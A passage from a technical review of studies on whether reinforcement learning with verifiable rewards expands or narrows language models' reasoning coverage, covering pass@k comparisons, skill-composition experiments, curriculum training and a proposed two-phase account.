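Some of the differences could be due to chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 23 would occur about a third of the time. The imbalance for the ProRL models is far too large to be due to chance. For both ProRL models and Skywork, the losses are clear but small compared with the roughly 2,400 to 2,700 questions that each model retained.

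Training can also make a model gain some questions and lose others, which a comparison of totals doesn't show. On a language task from LiveBench, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and its base model each solved 12 of 50 questions, but only 10 of these were the same, so the trained model had gained two and lost two.

The study also tracked DAPO training of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. On OlympiadBench, the trained model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300 it had gained only 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, coverage rose at some intermediate checkpoints but ended below its starting level. Comparing only the first and last models would have missed these temporary gains.

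### Outside mathematics and on newer models

Gains were more common outside mathematics. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 39 questions and lost 113 on factual, scientific, logical and programming tasks, compared with 9 gained and 62 lost in mathematics. On three puzzle tasks from Reasoning Gym, the first ProRL model outperformed its base model up to the largest number of attempts tested.

On other puzzles, the base model again caught up with or overtook ProRL when both had more attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL answered 28% of questions correctly in one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and ProRL 30%. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems in one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

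Answer format can distort such comparisons, because a checker may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected way. ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym and had learned the required formats, while its base model often did not follow them. The study therefore clarified the prompts and accepted more formats before counting gains, to avoid mistaking better formatting for better reasoning.

Work from 2026 has done more to explain the results than to test newer models. Chen and colleagues, for example, used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which dates from 2024. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) notes that the developers of many recent models release only the version trained with RLVR, so outsiders cannot compare it with the base model. The evidence therefore comes mainly from open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and may not apply to the largest current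 systems or to training on much more varied tasks.

### How the loss spreads during training

Comparing two finished models doesn't show when the trained one lost its solutions, so Song and colleagues treated training as a search for answers. After each epoch, they counted the training questions the model had solved at least once so far. They compared this with the number the unchanged base model solved when they drew the same number of answers from it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 easier questions and on 3,840 questions of medium difficulty.

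The model in training solved new questions faster at first, but it later slowed down and ended up solving fewer than the base model did with the same number of samples.

This is strong evidence that training on one question affects others. The count includes every question the model has ever solved, so forgetting a solution cannot lower it. GRPO receives no reward signal from a question until the model solves it. If questions were independent, the model would keep answering unsolved ones exactly as the base model does, and its count could not fall below the base model's. The number of distinct answers to unsolved questions also drops, which shows that the model's search narrowed on those questions.

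Song and colleagues then tried to counteract the narrowing by rewarding rare answers with a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the model had already given that answer to the question. The bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results. Subtracting a constant from the bonus, so that it also penalised often-repeated answers, worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until the model has given it four times and a penalty after that. This version beat ordinary GRPO on nearly all the test measures, averaged over three runs.

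The narrowing differs between prompts the model trained on and prompts it hasn't seen. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* reports that a model's answers after RLVR cluster into a few reasoning structures, and that the clustering differs enough between the two groups to identify the training prompts.

### How much the sign of the update explains

The trained models in these comparisons learned from both rewards and penalties, so the comparisons alone can't show whether either one caused a loss of coverage. Zhu and colleagues' runs suggest that rewards contribute more, since positive-only training lost coverage on MATH and negative-only training did not. But the comparisons also suggest causes that have little to do with whether answers are rewarded or penalised.

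Coverage also depends on the length of training. In Yue and colleagues' longer run, GRPO's coverage fell steadily even though its weighting of correct and wrong answers did not change. Another factor is that a loss of diversity on some questions can spread to others. Song and colleagues observed this spread with fully on-policy training, so neither clipping nor the reuse of old answers can have caused it.

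Some loss of entropy is also likely under any method that succeeds. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a question with $K$ possible correct responses and $M$ wrong ones. If the model is correct with probability $C$, its entropy over whole responses cannot exceed

$$-C\log C-(1-C)\log(1-C)+C\log K+(1-C)\log M.$$

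If a question has 10 possible correct responses and 990 possible wrong ones, the maximum entropy falls from 5.3 to 3.1 nats as accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. At a given accuracy, this maximum is the same whether training rewards correct responses or penalises wrong ones. The fall in maximum entropy does not imply a loss of coverage, because a higher success rate on a question always raises its pass@k.

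*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the fall in pass@k to "boundary" prompts, where success was already rare. On these prompts, training with few samples can converge on a wrong approach before a correct one appears. Under GRPO, a group with only wrong answers produces no update, so the push towards the wrong approach there would have to come from training on other prompts, as Song and colleagues' results suggest.

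Chen and colleagues blame continued training on questions the model can already solve. If one of eight answers is correct, they estimate a success rate of one in eight, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. Further updates on that question can then hardly raise its pass@256, but they still narrow the range of the model's answers. This estimate is sometimes too high. A question with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of producing a correct answer in a group of eight, and its pass@256 is only 72%. If a training set has many such questions, some will count as solved even though the model could still improve on them.

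They tested the explanation by restricting updates to questions with a given number of correct answers out of eight. Training only on questions with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The more correct answers the training questions had, the more pass@256 fell.

This experiment changed the balance of rewards and penalties along with the difficulty of the questions. GRPO would learn nothing from groups without a correct answer, so the first run must have used a method that penalises wrong answers even when all are wrong, and Chen and colleagues do score each wrong answer −1. If they selected questions by the same eight answers that they trained on, the first run used only penalties, on the hardest questions. In later runs, each additional correct answer would then have replaced a penalty with a reward, until the easiest group contained only rewards.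 Chen and colleagues predict the steadily growing loss of coverage from training on solved questions, but given Zhu and colleagues' results, it would also be expected from the sign of the updates.

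## Controlled tests of whether reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning

Comparing models by pass@k cannot prove that training created an ability, because a base model that fails a problem in a thousand attempts might still solve it in ten thousand. Some researchers therefore train for much longer, on tasks that the base model seems to fail regardless of the number of attempts. Others teach a model a known set of skills and test it on problems that need new combinations of them.

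### ProRL and longer training

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier studies had found no new abilities because training had stopped too early. As *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* summarises the argument, many runs ended after a few hundred steps, before the model had time to explore. The NVIDIA team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on tasks ranging from mathematics to logic puzzles.

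A longer run helps only if the model keeps producing varied answers. The team kept entropy up with Clip-Higher and other measures, and periodically reset the optimiser and replaced the reference model with the current one. The KL penalty grows as a model drifts from its reference, so a fixed reference would increasingly restrict further changes to the model. Each replacement resets the measured drift to zero.

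Liu and colleagues report that ProRL improved on some tasks where its base model failed at every number of attempts they tried. The counts in *The Invisible Leash* only partly support this. ProRL stayed ahead of its base model on a few puzzle tasks but fell behind it on leg counting. For both versions of ProRL, the questions that only the base model solved outnumbered those that only ProRL solved.

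ProRL changed the training length, task mix, clipping and reference model together, so its gains could come from any of these. Outsiders also cannot check all of the base model's pretraining data, which makes it hard to tell whether a solution is new.

### Composing functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this uncertainty by inventing the skills. Their model has to predict what a short program does to a string of letters. The program calls functions that reverse, shuffle or repeat the letters, under uninformative names such as "func_16", so the model could not have learned what each name means in earlier training.

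An independent commentary with the same title, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), describes the two stages of training. In the first, the prompts gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each function's definition, and the model trained on its own correct predictions. In the second, the prompts omitted the definitions, so the model had to recall them. A Level 1 problem uses one function, a Level 2 problem applies a second function to the output of the first, and so on.

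| Second-stage training | Result on composed problems |
|---|---|
| RL on Level 1 only | The model does not learn to compose |
| RL with some Level 2 problems | Large gains, including at levels deeper than any in training |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to composed problems | No comparable generalisation |

The Level 1 run, which used RL on single functions, is an important control. Predicting each function more accurately also improves results on chains of functions, which could look like a new ability to compose. Yuan and colleagues found that this training made the model excel at single functions but did not enable it to combine them.

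Pass@k results varied with depth. At Level 1, and to a lesser extent at Level 2, the model from the first stage caught up with the model trained with RL as the number of attempts grew, much as base models did in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues. From Level 3 upwards, the RL model kept a large lead at high k. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier negative results came from tasks that the base model could already solve with enough attempts.

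The ability also transferred to the Countdown arithmetic task. A model that had learned the basic skills of both tasks, but had trained on composition only with strings, outperformed models without that composition training. The transfer may come from a general method of working through a problem one part at a time, since it cannot come from knowledge of the string functions. The Llama model could have learned this method earlier from ordinary code. The experiment controls the model's knowledge of each function, but not its knowledge of nested function calls in general.

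Fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, a form of positive-only training, failed to teach composition here. The lack of penalties may be the reason, but GRPO also gives extra weight to rare successes and samples new answers as the model changes. Training with GRPO on positive advantages alone would separate the effect of penalties from the effects of these other differences.

### When reinforcement learning needs a first example

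Studies on mathematics also found that practising skills separately is not enough to teach models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately, without problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed when a solution required combining them. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that the reverse works better, since training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills.

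Studies agree less on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills when it has seen no examples of them combined. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of arithmetic problems over a finite field, where each part uses the result of the previous one. RL on chains of three to five parts produced large gains if earlier supervised training had included two-part chains. Without those examples it produced none, even though the model had all the separate skills. The paper notes that this finding is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

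The difficulty of the training problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues included two-function problems in the RL stage, and a model with no training in composition may occasionally solve one. It would almost never complete a chain of five parts, and GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL reached much higher accuracy when it followed supervised training. On chains of four string functions, direct RL stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on composed examples reached about 40%, and RL then raised this to about 50%, with half the token budget of the direct run. At a success rate of 3%, 78% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer, compared with fewer than 2% at a success rate of 40%.

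The difficulty of a composition depends on its structure as well as its number of steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented Countdown solutions as trees, in which each branch is a smaller calculation. Models trained with RL generalised to more numbers and to tree shapes absent from training. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained weaker on trees that were deepest on the right than on other trees of the same depth.

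### Models with known pre-training data

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of the training data by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on generated arithmetic word problems. Each problem has an underlying graph of quantities and their dependencies, and the number of operations in the graph sets the difficulty.

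Because the correct graph is known, a program can check every step of a solution. An answer counted towards pass@k only if every step and the final result were correct. This serves the same purpose as CoT-Pass@K without needing another language model to judge the reasoning.

The team trained the base model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran GRPO on four difficulty ranges, using 200,000 samples for each.

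| Test problems | Base model | Effect of RL on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Pass@128 close to its maximum | No gain from any of the four ranges |
| 11–14 operations | Some success within 128 attempts | Rises after RL on problems with 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Almost no success | Rises after RL on problems with 11–14 operations |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds abilities only when pre-training leaves room for improvement and the RL problems are at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

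*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* pointed out that a model can achieve such a gain by performing each step more reliably, without learning any new type of step. If the success rate per operation rose from 70% to 80%, pass@128 would rise from 10% to 77% on problems requiring twenty operations. On problems requiring ten, pass@128 would already be 97% before the improvement, so it could barely rise.

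RL on the easiest data, problems with 7 to 10 operations, also improved single-attempt accuracy within the familiar range, but Zhang and colleagues did not find the same improvement on harder problems. This suggests that reliability is not the whole explanation. Long problems may require skills that short ones do not train, such as keeping track of many intermediate quantities.

Zhang and colleagues believe their conditions reconcile the earlier studies, because pre-training covers mathematics and coding benchmarks well. This would explain why pass@k fails to rise on those benchmarks, but not why it falls. In the longest run by Yue and colleagues, pass@k fell on the Omni-MATH test problems, even though the base model had plenty of room to improve on them.

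A second experiment varied how much of the pre-training data came from a new setting, where a setting is a problem template such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pre-training covered problems of up to 20 operations in a familiar setting, but only two-operation problems in the new one. RL then used both settings equally. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL failed to extend the model's skills to it. When it made up 1%, the model could solve even 20-operation problems in the new setting after RL.

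One percent of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million. The result supports the idea that RL can teach a model to combine simple steps into long solutions, provided the model has already been trained thoroughly on those steps.

They also compared RL with mid-training, which continues next-token training on a narrower set of problems, in this case those with 11 to 14 operations. With what they count as equal compute, combining mid-training with RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the compute for mid-training worked best on problems just beyond the original range, while a larger share of RL helped more on problems further beyond it.

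The paper's claim about rewarding valid steps is less well supported. It reports that adding such rewards raised pass@1 by 4 to 5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. *Reproduction logbook*, an informal check for a reproducibility challenge, confirmed five of the paper's claims but rejected this one. In the released results for the hardest problems, the rate of shortcuts fell from 0.460 to 0.380 and 0.250 under the two versions of the reward, but pass@128 also fell, from 0.428 to 0.031 and 0.007. Penalising invalid reasoning may therefore have removed much of the model's coverage.

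### A curriculum with help from a teacher

Chen and colleagues selected real mathematics problems that their base model had not solved in 256 attempts and retested the model on them after each epoch of ordinary RLVR. A noticeable fraction became solvable, both among problems similar to the training data and on a separate benchmark. As training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains.

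When a test includes only problems the base model failed to solve, some improvement is likely even without training. A problem with a true success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and a 54% chance of being solved in the next 256. Drawing a second set of answers from the unchanged base model would show how many of these problems it solves by chance.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a deliberate attempt to extend the range of problems a model can solve. Each of the three rounds began by sampling 256 answers per training problem with each of three random seeds, to estimate how many attempts the model needed to solve it. Supervised training followed, using a few worked solutions from a teacher model for ten problems that the model had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it had not solved.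 GRPO then trained the model on a range of problems chosen using the same difficulty estimates.

The study compared the curriculum with the base model and ordinary RLVR on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The curriculum raised average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The table counts individual test problems, and its last column is calculated from the study's totals before and after training.

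| Model | Unsolved by the base model | Of these, solved after the curriculum | Previously solved, now unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 53 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 170 | 90 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 39 | 6 |
| Total | 538 | 226 | 38 |

Luck should produce about as many losses as gains, so it cannot explain 226 gains against 38 losses. The individual rows are less certain, because the reported pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems before training rather than 86. The total over all five models is close to what the scores imply.

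It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from RL. The teacher's solutions give the model information that rewards alone cannot, and distillation raised coverage in earlier comparisons without any RL. The main experiments do not test a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, or one that follows the curriculum without them. The model probably did not learn its new answers by copying, because only about 20 problems per round had such solutions, but even a few examples can teach a general approach to solving problems.

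The base models' scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge other models' reasoning, answers only 15.2% of MATH500 problems correctly on its first attempt here. Qwen2.5-7B scores 17.7%, about half of what Yue and colleagues measured. A tight limit on answer length or a strict answer format could explain this. If so, the models may already have been able to work out some of the newly solved problems but failed to finish their answers or format them correctly.

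Ordinary RLVR sometimes raised coverage too. On Qwen3-8B, it raised pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025 and from 91.7% to 96.4% on MATH500, slightly more than the curriculum did in both cases. On Llama, it lowered pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. The average change of −0.5 points combines large effects in both directions.

### An early phase and a later one

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* proposes that narrowing and expansion occur in different phases of training. Early on, the model's output narrows because it mostly samples approaches that are already likely. Positive advantages strengthen those that work and negative ones weaken those that fail, while the probability of a rare but better approach barely changes.

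Later in training, the common approach is so likely that further rewards barely raise its probability. When the model samples the rarer, better approach, the group's mean reward lies between the rewards for the two approaches. The better approach therefore gets a positive advantage, and the common one, which training had previously rewarded, gets a negative one. Probability then shifts towards the rarer approach, and coverage can grow.

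The paper derives this from the expected change in an option's logit. With exact averages, that change is $\eta\,\pi_v A_v$, as in the covariance account, where $A_v$ is the option's reward minus the average reward under the current policy. The table applies the formula to a common approach, a rare one and a wrong one, and gives each change per unit of step size.

| Situation | Probabilities | Rewards | Common | Rare | Wrong |
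|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 | 0.5, 1, 0 | +0.090 | +0.033 | −0.123 |
| Late | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.5, 1, 0 | −0.019 | +0.024 | −0.005 |
| Late, equal rewards | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | 1, 1, 0 | +0.009 | +0.001 | −0.010 |

The second phase appears only if the rare approach earns a higher reward than the common one, but in RLVR every correct answer earns the same reward. The paper suggests that the ratio of new to old probabilities creates differences among correct answers. However, that ratio reflects how much the model has changed since sampling and is not systematically related to how good an approach is.

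A better justification is that one early choice in a solution can lead to a correct answer more often than another. If the usual opening succeeds half the time and a rare opening always succeeds, their average rewards are 0.5 and 1, as in the second row. But training also improves the steps that follow the usual opening. Once that opening always succeeds too, training no longer favours the rare one, as in the third row. Expansion therefore depends on whether the model finds the rare opening before it learns to succeed every time with the usual one.

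The paper demonstrates the two phases in a simulation with three actions, graded rewards and two samples per update. Its language model experiments instead test whether training only on negative advantages preserves diversity. GRPO-N and GSPO-N are versions of GRPO and GSPO that drop all positive advantages. The table gives pass@256 in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on MATH.

| Training | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro |
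|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 97.5 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 97.5 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 90.6 |
| GRPO-N | 100.0 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| GSPO | 97.5 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 90.6 |
| GSPO-N | 100.0 | 73.3 | 53.3 | 93.8 |

GRPO-N solved six more of the 30 AIME 2025 problems than the base model or GRPO, and its entropy on the MATH test set rose well above the base model's. This agrees with the earlier evidence that penalties preserve variety. But GSPO, which uses both kinds of advantage, solved two more AIME 2025 problems than GSPO-N, so dropping rewards does not always help. Because MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, a model can reach 100% on it by guessing if it has enough attempts.

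None of these runs tracked the probability of a rare approach through an early and a late phase. Entropy fell and then rose under GRPO-N, GSPO and GSPO-N, as one might expect from the two-phase account, but a rise in entropy does not show that a better approach has become more likely. GRPO-N also removes the positive advantages that raise the rare approach's probability in the second phase. It has to rely on penalties to the common approach, which shift probability to the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities.

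Several longer runs contradict the proposed order. In the DAPO run from *The Invisible Leash*, losses on OlympiadBench increasingly outweighed gains as training continued. Tang and colleagues' n-gram measures also showed more repetition and less novelty with further training. One could reply that these runs ended before the second phase began. The account gives no way to predict when that phase should start, so a run without expansion cannot refute it.

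### Results from closed systems

ProRL, the two main synthetic studies and the curriculum study all used models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. The synthetic tasks divide into steps that a researcher can list in advance. A mathematician working on an open problem may not know which skills a solution needs, so success at combining known functions is only indirect evidence about reasoning on open problems.

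The strongest systems of 2026 have produced results on open mathematical problems, which had no published solutions for a model to memorise. But their developers have not released the base models or enough detail about training to show whether the ability came from pre-training, supervised examples, RL, a search over many attempts, or some combination of these. To isolate RL's contribution, researchers would need to compare each model with the version from just before RL, giving both the same tools and the same number of attempts.
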